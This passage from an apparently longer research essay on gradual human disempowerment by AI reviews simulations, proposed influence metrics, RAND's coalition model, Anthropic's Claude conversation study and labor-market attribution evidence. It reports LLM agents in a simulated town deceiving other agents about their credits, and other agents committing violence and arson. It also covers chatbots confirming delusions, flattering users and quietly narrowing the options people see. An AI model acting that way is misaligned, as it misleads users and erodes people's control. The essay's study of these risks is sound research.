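In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents driven by language models. Every town had the same jobs, starting resources, and rules against theft, violence, arson and deception. Agents could die if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to delete them. Proposals needed 70% approval, and agents had to go to the town hall to vote.

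| Model running the agents | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None | 332 votes, 98% in favor |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10, all gone within four days | Rapid violence and arson | Few proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Rose throughout | Moderate |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Few | No votes |
| A mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | Rose, then leveled off | Most votes, many against |

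The town run by Claude partly resembles the proxy story. It had a perfect record on the crime count, which covered only punches, thefts and arson. But it also had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits and said it had none when the records showed it had some. The agents were not trying to improve the crime count, so this shows only that a good figure can miss other misconduct.

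An agent's neighbors also seemed to affect how often it broke the rules. Grok agents broke them in 4.6% of their actions in a town of their own, but in 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run of each town, and they used cheaper models rather than each company's best.

No humans lived in these towns, so they can't show humans losing influence. The towns also had an unusually reliable government. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a follow-up on enforcing rules, notes that one party runs every agent and the software that applies the rules. Real buyers and sellers may use agents from different organizations, with no referee they all trust.

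Larger simulations exist, but researchers have used them to study other questions. AgentSociety has more than 10,000 agents who work, travel and shop in a simulated city, and OASIS can run up to a million agents, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). OASIS can run that many partly because it doesn't use a language model for every action. Researchers have used AgentSociety to study polarization, inflammatory messages, basic income and hurricanes, according to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025). *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) examines how even polarization can depend on the way researchers describe the agents' personalities.

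*When artificial agents begin to outperform us* simulates four kinds of agents (cooperators, defectors, super-reciprocators and free riders) over 157,097 iterations to examine whether AI agents "trump human agency". But none of the four kinds represents a human whose influence could rise or fall. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) models human decision power directly.

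*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) simulates four agents with unequal power sharing a common resource for twelve rounds. Some act earlier or have greater rights to take from the resource, and cooperation proved fragile. The researchers left out communication, punishment and coalitions, the kinds of response that Jedlička expects to interrupt a slow failure, so the simulation cannot show whether they would work.

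Trading rules can matter a great deal even in a tiny economy. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four artificial buyers and four artificial sellers the same goods, costs and instructions, and changed only the rules for trading. The traders achieved 88.6% of the possible gains when a central system matched everyone's bids, but only 56.4% when they bargained in random pairs.

Researchers could use Chupilkin's method to test gradual disempowerment. They could run two simulated governments that differ only in whether their revenue comes from human characters' work or from AI companies, and compare how each treats its citizens. They would still need to interpret the result cautiously, because the language models running both governments would have learned how officials behave from records of states that needed people.

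## Attempts to measure human loss of influence

Researchers who worry about gradual disempowerment have had to propose measures of human influence, because no real country has a log of the kind a simulated town can keep, showing who voted, who paid whom and who broke the rules. Good measures would answer much of the complaint that these researchers' stories are vague, because they could then say in advance which measure should fall and by how much.

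### Indicators for the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for each of the three systems they discuss.

- **Economy:** Labor's share of GDP, a separate share for AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, the amount they spend without supervision, and the division of wealth between industries that rely on AI and industries that rely on people.
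- **Culture:** The proportion of widely consumed content that people create, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI become. They also want tests of whether AI can move people emotionally, write persuasively or invent ideologies, since most existing tests cover science and mathematics.
- **State:** The complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and whether elections and similar mechanisms still change what governments do.

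They would also watch for influence passing from one system to another, for example by tracking how much AI takes part in lobbying.

Some of these measures are harder to calculate or interpret than they look. Suppose a law firm charges $1,000 for a contract that AI drafted and a lawyer checked. A statistician could credit the AI with the $5 the firm paid for the software, or with the $800 of work the lawyer no longer had to do. AI's share of GDP would depend heavily on which rule the statistician chose. The complexity of legislation is a proxy for whether people can understand the law, and a government could reduce it by passing very short laws that leave all the details to an automated agency.

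Kulveit and colleagues admit a deeper problem, that they have no external reference point for many of these systems. For example, a fall in labor's share of US GDP from its usual 60% to 45% would be easy to see, but nobody knows what share people need to keep their influence.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) helps explain why reference points are missing. A company's directors can compare its results with their plan, but humanity has no such plan because it has no central authority or explicit objectives. Its goals emerge from billions of people interacting through markets, institutions and culture.

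Loss of cultural influence may be the hardest to measure. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can in principle recognize economic or political loss, but that cultural loss is harder to notice because culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it. If AI gradually changed what people find beautiful or worth defending, they would experience this as wanting different things. A survey showing that people are happy with their culture would therefore be weak evidence that they still had influence over it. The argument is plausible, but it comes close to making the claim impossible to disprove. Parents, churches and advertisers have long shaped what people want, so a defender of the claim needs some way to tell a harmful change of taste from an ordinary one.

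### Help or displacement?

Many proposed indicators measure how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post from January 2026, points out that such measures do not distinguish uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. If everyone had AI write all their code, they would not necessarily lose anything important, and many would welcome the help. Kulveit and colleagues had listed the same problem among their open research questions a year earlier.

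Two benefit offices in which AI drafts 90% of decisions would report the same level of AI use, even if their caseworkers had very different amounts of influence. In one, caseworkers might spend twenty minutes on each draft, change the ones they disagree with, and be able to get the software's rules rewritten. In the other, they might have forty seconds per draft and approve everything.

The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who work with AI in a given job. It also treats "rubber-stamping" of AI decisions as a possible sign of disempowerment. Counting the options open to people would not be enough either. If an AI gives someone a remote control to the universe without explaining what the buttons do, that person hasn't gained much power.

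RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), by the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, proposes more specific signs to track over time: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI system has authority over one task or many. His own use of AI shows why a simple count misleads. He says his agency has grown in many ways, because he can now build apps and simulations. But he writes down his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

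Overrides are a better measure than use, but they are still ambiguous. Suppose caseworkers override 1% of the AI's recommendations. They may be catching every mistake if the AI is wrong 1% of the time, but they are missing at least four in five if it is wrong 5% of the time. An inspector could find out which is true by slipping deliberately wrong recommendations into the queue and counting how many the caseworkers catch. A commenter on the post warned that such tests tend to cover the failures people expect and overlook institutional ones. An office may spot an error and still do nothing, for example because admitting it would expose the office to a lawsuit.

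### Counting the groups that can decide

Moon and Boudreaux, in their model for RAND, a US research organization, count who can decide an outcome, regardless of who does the work. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive for a choice if its members, when they agree, get the outcome they want whatever everyone else prefers. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would make it no longer decisive.

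They identify three routes by which AI can erode human agency:

- **Human disenfranchisement:** Fewer people hold decision-making roles.
- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems gain decision-making power and become members of decisive coalitions.
- **AI agenda control:** AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

They also propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and the mix of humans and AI systems in them.

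For example, a committee with five seats and majority voting has ten minimal coalitions, because any three members can decide and there are ten ways to choose three members from five. If AI systems take over two of the seats, only one of the ten coalitions is all human, so the three remaining people can get their way without an AI vote only if they all agree.

| Seats run by AI | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
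|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first AI seat removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, the second removes three and the third removes the last one. People therefore lose most of their ability to decide without AI with the first seat, when they still hold four of the five seats and few would see reason for alarm.

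Of RAND's three metrics, only composition changes here. Each minimal coalition still has three members, and each seat still belongs to six of the ten coalitions, so size and distribution stay the same. Other reforms would affect other metrics. If the committee abolished two human seats and gave AI none, any two of the three remaining people could decide. Every coalition would still be all human, but the minimum size would fall from three to two. If the committee kept its five people and added two AI seats, it would need four votes out of seven, and five of its 35 minimal coalitions would be all human.

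Agenda control is the most difficult route to measure. Suppose a committee of five people is hiring a manager after an AI system has cut fifty applicants to two. The committee still has ten all-human coalitions, but none of them can hire any of the other forty-eight. An auditor would notice the loss only by checking who is decisive over all fifty applicants. Boudreaux calls this route practically invisible because people don't know about the options the AI left out. The committee could make the loss visible by having someone read a random sample of the rejected applications and report how many deserved a place on the shortlist.

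Counting coalitions also leaves out how members behave. Suppose the two AI seats run on the same model and always vote together, while the three people vote independently, each as likely to say yes as no. The AI pair loses only when all three people oppose it, so it wins 7 times in 8, or about 88% of the time. If all five members voted independently, each would be on the winning side only about 69% of the time. The number of coalitions in the table is the same in both cases. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, the sociologist Coleman (1968) similarly considered his own analysis of voting rules a useful input to predictions of behavior but not a basis for them.

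Moon and Boudreaux also define an end state, which most of these proposals lack. In it, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Boudreaux describes this as a world where AI systems are in control and would have to choose to return power, people may no longer have the skills to take it back, and removing the systems would be costly and complicated.

Taken alone, though, the definition describes concentrated power, regardless of who holds it. A human dictator satisfies it, but a committee of five AI systems that decides by majority vote does not, because it has ten minimal coalitions, even though no human decides anything. Anyone who uses distance from the end state as a warning would also have to report the human share of coalitions.

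RAND's most useful recommendation may be to test reversibility, meaning whether an organization could restore human decision-making. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly separates present influence, scored from 0 for none to 1 for strong, from a second measure that is low when permanent loss looks likely. A tax office that automated all its decisions last month would score low on the first measure but could score high on the second if its former clerks were still available. The scoring involves judgments about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count, and a single number does not show how influence is shared among people.

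Boudreaux says his team is developing "agency audits", which governments and companies could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. So far, RAND's model shows that human agency can be defined precisely enough to measure in a committee with written rules. Listing the decisive coalitions in a national economy would be much harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, which appeared two months after RAND's model, still calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone.

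### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

The largest body of data comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, someone might ask an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear a forest. The AI could mislead her about which species live there, pressure her into caring less about them, or write a comment that does not express her view.

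This definition sensibly distinguishes help from displacement, at least for individuals. Someone who relies on GPS may no longer be able to navigate by the stars, but Sharma and colleagues don't consider her disempowered, because she still gets where she wants to go.

The trouble is that a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values. The researchers therefore measured disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

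| What the AI might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | A severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

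Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

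Low rates can still affect many people. At the severe rate for beliefs, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases.

The ratings are less reliable than they first appear. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels. A rater who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Even a low error rate matters because severe cases are rare. If the model wrongly gave a severe rating for beliefs to one ordinary conversation in 5,000, those mistakes would make up about a quarter of the severe cases it reported.

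### More common, and well liked

Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10% of the sample. Signs of actual harm rose that summer and fell toward the end of the period.

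This is weak evidence that AI is becoming more disempowering, because people who press a feedback button are not typical users. Also, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have complained about them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the ratings. The researchers could not tell which of several explanations was right.

Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

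This is close to the mechanism in Part I of Christiano's post. A thumbs up is easy to measure, while helping someone think clearly is not, and a company that trained its chatbot only on ratings could end up rewarding flattery. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this idea using 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one that scored best on a preference model, a kind of reward model. Choosing from more answers did not change the rate of disempowering ones much in either direction, though Christiano's story might lead one to expect an increase.

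### From users to institutions

The study covers one company's chatbot and examines each conversation separately, so it cannot follow a person over months. Anthropic also studied its own product using its own models, a conflict of interest that independent record-keepers would avoid. The researchers did publish their prompts so that others can repeat the analysis on other chatbots.

The more important limit for the debate about slow failure is that the study measures individuals, not their collective influence over the state. The state could stop needing taxes from the users in the sample even if they all had clear beliefs. Many people could also follow bad romantic advice from a chatbot without changing who controls the army.

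Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even though people still take part in it.

The study did not test that workplace hypothesis. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the indicators researchers would still need: how often AI shapes consequential decisions, how much influence people keep, and when individual dependence on AI leaves people formally accountable but less able to exercise meaningful control.

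### An index and a dashboard

Two other projects look at society as a whole, but they measure different things from each other and from RAND.

The AI Power Disparity Index, proposed in 2025, would track power among universities, civil society, the technology sector and governments. For each pair, it would record one group's resources, how that group can use them to influence the other, which of the other's actions it can affect and by how much, and what each would have to give up to exert or resist that influence. A technology company's power over a university, for example, might include research funding and the ability to hire away the university's staff.

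No one has calculated the index yet. Its designers want experts from all four groups to choose the indicators through repeated anonymous surveys. They do not aim for equal power, since governments should arguably have more power than companies to make regulations.

Every group in the index consists of people, so it is well suited to studying the worry that AI helps some people dominate others, and it should appeal to critics who see slow failure as a story about capitalism. But if all four groups lost influence to AI systems at the same rate, the balance among them might not change.

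*Tracking AI Influence* is a public website inspired by the idea of gradual disempowerment. It gathers indicators of AI's influence in the economy, culture and society, along with recent news. This is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues asked for, but it again leaves unclear whether AI is helping people or displacing them, because AI can gain influence over a task without people losing control of the result. The news calls for particular caution, because there will always be stories about AI taking over human roles, whether or not people are losing influence overall.

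### What would worry or reassure a defender?

Kulveit and colleagues also list as an open question the thresholds beyond which human influence is in serious danger. Apart from RAND's end state, none of these projects gives a level that should cause alarm. The following values only illustrate what a defender might say.

| Measure | A worrying value | A reassuring value |
|---|---|---|
| Labor's share of US GDP | Falls from 60% to 40%, and household spending falls with it | Stays near 60% after AI can do most jobs |
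| AI's share of GDP | Reaches 50%, with AI systems choosing how to spend most of it | Reaches 50%, with most households owning some of it and able to redirect it |
| Major corporate decisions | AI makes 80%, and boards almost never reverse one | AI makes 80%, and boards often reverse them or change its instructions |
| Widely consumed content | People create 5%, and new human work rarely finds an audience | People create half or more |
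| Complexity of legislation | Most lawmakers cannot explain a bill without AI | Most can explain its main effects unaided |
| Planted errors in AI recommendations | Reviewers catch 10% | Reviewers catch 90% |
| All-human deciding coalitions | None in the courts, the army or the budget process | A majority, with people also choosing the options |
| Severe potential in conversations | 1 in 50 in a representative sample | Still about 1 in 1,000 after years of heavier use |
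| AI Power Disparity Index | Companies' power over governments rises every year | Governments can still impose rules that companies oppose |
| AI influence dashboard | AI's influence rises as successful human challenges to it disappear | AI's influence rises, and human challenges succeed as often as before |

Several rows have the same amount of AI in both columns, and the worrying value differs from the reassuring one in whether people can still reverse a decision. Few organizations now record this. A worrying value would not show that AI was the cause, and the levels could serve as a test only if a defender of the slow-failure story chose them beforehand.

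A good reading on a measure of human influence should reassure defenders of slow-failure stories less if their theory predicts that the measure will fall late. In Kulveit and colleagues' model, wages collapse late in automation, so healthy wages in the early years would be only mildly reassuring. Testing whether caseworkers can still catch their software's mistakes might give an earlier warning, because they could lose that ability while their pay was still rising.

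## Separating AI's effects from other causes of decline

Suppose a country's benefit offices start using AI, and three years later claimants win half as many appeals as before. The AI may be to blame, but perhaps the government also cut legal aid, or the offices began making fewer mistakes.

Anyone who blames AI for a decline needs a comparison case, such as offices that did not adopt it. The decline should begin after adoption and be larger in offices that leave more to the AI (a dose-response pattern). It should also remain after researchers allow for rival causes such as the cuts in legal aid.

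### The share of a risk due to one cause

Climate scientists face this problem whenever reporters ask whether climate change caused a heatwave. The National Academies' *Attribution of Extreme Weather Events in the Context of Climate Change* (2016) explains why a yes or no is rarely possible: most heatwaves could have happened anyway. Scientists can ask instead how much more likely climate change made it. Let p1 be the chance of such an event in the actual world, and p0 the chance in a world that is identical except for the cause in question. Then

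share of risk due to the cause = 1 − p0/p1

If climate change raises the yearly chance of a heatwave from 2% to 5%, the share of such heatwaves attributable to it is 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 60%. On average, three of every five such heatwaves in the warmer world would not have happened without climate change, though nobody can tell which three.

The first study of this kind looked at the European heatwave of 2003. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, the researchers ran a climate model with and without human influence and counted how often the summer passed a certain temperature. They concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk, which would make it responsible for at least half of the total risk.

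AI's apparent role in a decline also depends on whether the question is about the decline's size or its likelihood. One team called the Russian heatwave of 2010 largely natural, while another found a significant human influence. Both could be right, because warming had added little to the temperature but had made a heatwave that severe three times as likely, from once in 99 years to once in 33. People could disagree about a fall in hiring in the same way if some ask how much of it AI caused and others ask how much more likely AI made a fall that large.

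### Why societies have no p0

Climate scientists estimate p0, the probability of an event without human greenhouse gas emissions, by running physics-based models hundreds of times with those emissions left out. Nobody has a comparable model of a society, so economists can't rerun the years since 2022 without chatbots and count how often hiring falls. AI also reached most countries at about the same time, which leaves few unaffected places for comparison.

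Even climate scientists are wary of inferring climate change's share of the harm to people from its share of the extreme weather. Perkins-Kirkpatrick, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *On the attribution of the impacts of extreme weather events*, studied a day in July 2006 when heat killed about 60 people in London. Climate change accounted for 46–67% of the risk of a day that hot, but only 37–50% of the risk of that many deaths. Likewise, AI's share of the risk that people lose their jobs would be a poor guide to its share of the risk that they lose political influence.

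Economists have to use comparison groups as a stand-in for p0. The case they have studied most closely is entry-level jobs.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to study employment in occupations highly exposed to AI. In these occupations, which include software development and customer service, language models could speed up many of the tasks. By September 2025, employment of workers aged 22–25 in these occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for shocks to each company. Employment of experienced workers had held steady.

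Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) have since extended the study to June 2026, using data on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month and a simpler comparison. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers the exposed jobs had in November 2022, they now have 89 instead of the 110 they would have if they had kept pace with the other jobs, a shortfall of about 19%. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

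Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, so this is not mass unemployment. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and workers aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. But entry-level jobs are where people learn the skills they would need to check an AI's work, and in Clarke's account, lock-in through dependence begins when people stop learning those skills.

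There is some sign of a dose-response pattern. Employment of young workers fell in jobs where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, but not in jobs where they mostly use it for help with their own work. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment of young workers fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and the drop was smallest in the states that use it least, though those states surely differ in other ways too.

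Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not estimated a causal effect, and two of their own checks give reason for caution. Employment of young workers fell 18 percentage points further in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, but the difference halved to 9 points when they allowed for how many workers in each occupation had degrees. Between 2022 and 2024, a national survey showed a gap of about 2 points, which could be chance, while the ADP payroll records showed 13. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services.

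### The same decline in Denmark

ADP's records do not show which companies use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked about AI use in a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to government records and compared how pay and hours had changed since November 2022 for chatbot users and similar workers who did not use chatbots.

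Chatbot users earned more than non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT existed. The study rules out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% after two years. The 2025 version, which FlowingData (2025) summarized from a news report, ruled out effects larger than 1%.

Young workers lost ground in several exposed occupations in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not reduce young workers' share of employment any more than other workplaces did. Humlum and Vestergaard's central estimate of adoption's effect on that share is about zero. They calculate that adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of the 0.6-point fall, or nearly a quarter of it.

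I think this is the best evidence against blaming AI, because the dose-response pattern disappears when researchers measure the dose directly. But the comparison can't detect an effect that is the same in every workplace, a problem economists call the missing intercept. If every employer cut junior hiring by 10% because managers expected AI to do the work soon, workplaces with and without chatbots would change by the same amount, and the study would find no effect.

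Humlum and Vestergaard reply that the exposed occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed at 20%, and that 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their pay. The stable share is fairly reassuring about workers in general, though it could hide a loss among young workers. The survey result is weaker evidence, because the survey went only to people who had jobs in these occupations and so missed anyone who had failed to get one.

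The Danish records also stop in December 2024, and AI agents have improved greatly since then. But in a survey from November 2025 to January 2026, described in NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, about 90% of firms reported no effect of AI on employment over the previous three years. About 20% expected it to reduce employment over the next three.

### Interest rates and earlier slumps

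In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) call ChatGPT's launch "a faulty natural experiment". They found that the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations started rising in early 2022. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates that March, eight months before the launch. When they allowed exposed occupations to respond to interest rates differently than other occupations did, the period after the launch explained almost nothing more.

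Unemployment claims miss many graduates who never found a first job, so Frank and colleagues also examined LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward were less likely to enter AI-exposed jobs than earlier graduates, and this gap also appeared before ChatGPT's release.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, answered that interest rates do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. In their August update, the 18-point decline was unchanged after they controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. That check is limited because their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods.

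The evidence on timing is better. Young workers in AI-exposed jobs gained about 13 points on their peers by mid-2020, during the pandemic, lost that gain by November 2022, and then fell about 17 points further. A return to normal after the pandemic can explain only the first loss, and the second continued after interest rates had leveled off and started to fall.

A general slowdown in hiring could also hurt the young most, even if no employer singled them out. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) mentions this explanation in its review of the research. Suppose a company employs 100 people aged 22–25 and a quarter of them turn 26 each year. If it stops hiring, it will have at most 75 employees in that age group a year later, while most of its older staff will still be there.

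Young workers in industries now exposed to generative AI had similar relative job losses in two earlier downturns, before chatbots could have caused them. Using public data, Meng and Chen (2026) found in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* that young workers' employment in these industries had recently fallen about 16% relative to older workers and other industries. By the same measure, it fell about 15% in the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and about 18% after the 2008 financial crisis. But older workers' employment in these industries also fell in both earlier slumps, whereas this time it seems to have held up.

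The newest graduates show no clear effect from AI either. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that unemployment among these graduates did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026 compared with older graduates or young people without degrees.

AI has probably contributed to the American decline. The main evidence is that the gap kept widening as the other causes faded, but we can't tell from these studies whether AI's share is 10% or 80%.

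### Labor's share was already falling

Changes in labor's share of income, which Kulveit and colleagues propose as an indicator, are also hard to attribute to AI. By one official US measure, which covers nonfarm businesses, the share fell from about 63% in 2000 to about 57% in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. Economists have blamed cheaper machinery, imports, weaker unions and the growth of a few very large companies. Part of the fall may come from how statisticians divide self-employed people's income between pay and profit.

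Suppose the share is 49% in 2035. Someone who assumes it would otherwise have stayed at 57% will attribute the 8-point loss to AI. Someone who extends the trend from 2000 to 2016 in a straight line will attribute none of it to AI, because that line also reaches about 49% in 2035. Neither assumption is obviously right, since much of the earlier fall came in the 2000s. Defenders of the slow-failure stories should therefore choose a baseline in advance, along with their warning levels.

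### The dispute over social media

Depression and self-harm among American teenagers began to rise around 2012, as smartphones became common. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt blamed phones and social media. In 2019 two other psychologists, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, examined surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being.

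That didn't settle the matter, partly because comparisons between people miss effects they all share, a problem known as the missing intercept. If a school's whole social life moves online, a girl without a phone may become lonelier too, and comparing her with her classmates will hide the harm.

Other researchers found better comparisons. Facebook opened to American colleges a few at a time from 2004, and economists later found that students' mental health got worse after it reached their campus. In 2018 another team paid adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, and the adults became slightly happier. But these findings may not fully apply to thirteen-year-olds with smartphones. In 2023 a National Academies committee concluded that research had not shown that social media changed teenagers' health across the population. Australia still banned under-16s from having social media accounts, starting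 in December 2025.

So more than ten years after the trend began, researchers were still arguing about the effects of a few products on outcomes that doctors already recorded. Gradual disempowerment involves many more products and an outcome with no agreed measure. If the decline took ten years, proof that AI had caused it might come too late to be useful. Governments would have to decide how much evidence is enough to act on, as Australia did.

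### When AI makes an older problem worse

A critic who thinks AI adds nothing new might still accept that it can strengthen an existing cause of decline. Suppose corporate lobbying gives an industry a 2% chance each year of getting its regulator abolished, and AI raises this to 5% by making lobbyists more effective. Without lobbying, the chance would be zero. AI then accounts for 60% of the risk, because removing it would lower the chance from 5% to 2%, but lobbying accounts for all of the risk, including the part AI added.

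The shares add up to 160%. The National Academies point out that shares for several causes need not add up to 100%, because an event may need more than one of them. A critic of capitalism and an AI researcher could each quote a correct figure and wrongly believe that it refuted the other.

Choosing a remedy requires knowing what each measure would change. Keeping AI out of lobbying would bring the risk back to 2%. A ban on corporate lobbying would remove the risk but might be much harder to pass. The cause may matter even less to an unemployed 23-year-old, who needs training or income either way.

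Knowing the cause matters more for predictions. If high interest rates caused the fall in junior hiring, hiring should recover as rates come down. If AI caused it, the fall should deepen as AI improves, and cheaper borrowing might even speed it up by helping companies pay for automation.

### Designs that could do better

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can mislead, because people choose whether to use it and the two groups may already differ in other ways. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a Substack post, suggests that this choice explains why controlled studies mostly find the largest benefits among less skilled workers, while national data show them among the better paid.

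Staggered adoption helps isolate AI's effects if the order of adoption has little to do with the outcome. A government that can install an AI system in only a few benefit offices at a time could go in alphabetical order, and researchers could compare the offices that have it with those still waiting. If the government started with the worst-run offices, the comparison would be much less useful. Staff who know the system is coming may also change their behavior early, so researchers should record when the government announced it.

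Researchers can also look for AI's effects by observing what happens when people lose access to it. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to get around the ban. An office could run a cleaner test by switching off its AI for a month and counting how many cases its staff still decided correctly. This would measure how dependent the office had become, though a month is probably too short to show whether lost skills would return.

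Choosing at random which offices get the AI first is better still. Suppose 100 of 200 benefit offices receive it this year and the other 100 wait two years. If the share of appeals that claimants win varies between offices with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 4 points. Researchers could also compare how many trainees each group hired and how many planted errors its caseworkers caught.

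Such a trial would miss any harm that appears only after the courts, newspapers and ministries around an office have adopted AI too. Assigning the AI to whole regions would come closer to those conditions but leave fewer cases to compare. With 20 regions that varied as much as the offices did, the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect would rise from about 4 points to about 13.

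## Observations that would count against the stories

A trial in 200 benefit offices can help settle the argument about slow failure only if the people arguing expect different results, and often they don't. If automation went badly in one office, a defender of the stories, a critic who blames ordinary bureaucracy and an optimist who expects the problem to be fixed could all think they had been proved right.

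Researchers have looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's minds, but mostly in arguments about faster kinds of AI catastrophe.

### Published cruxes and forecasts

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They asked the interviewees which events would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to score. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

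The question closest to gradual disempowerment asks whether AI will cause "administrative disempowerment" by 2030. The answer is yes if AI systems in any country do one of the following:

- freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population, or assets worth 0.5% of GDP, for over a year
- keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months
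- limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for a year

This is far more specific than anything in Christiano's post. The superforecasters gave it a 16% chance on average. The public forecasting site Metaculus asked the same question in *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, where the combined estimate of 16 forecasters was 7.9%.

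Such an event would roughly double the experts' estimate of the risk of extinction, from 17% to about 32%, judging by the five who answered this question. The superforecasters' estimates would rise 13-fold on average, but one person accounts for nearly all of that increase. This forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance and would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The other seven would, on average, hardly change their estimates.

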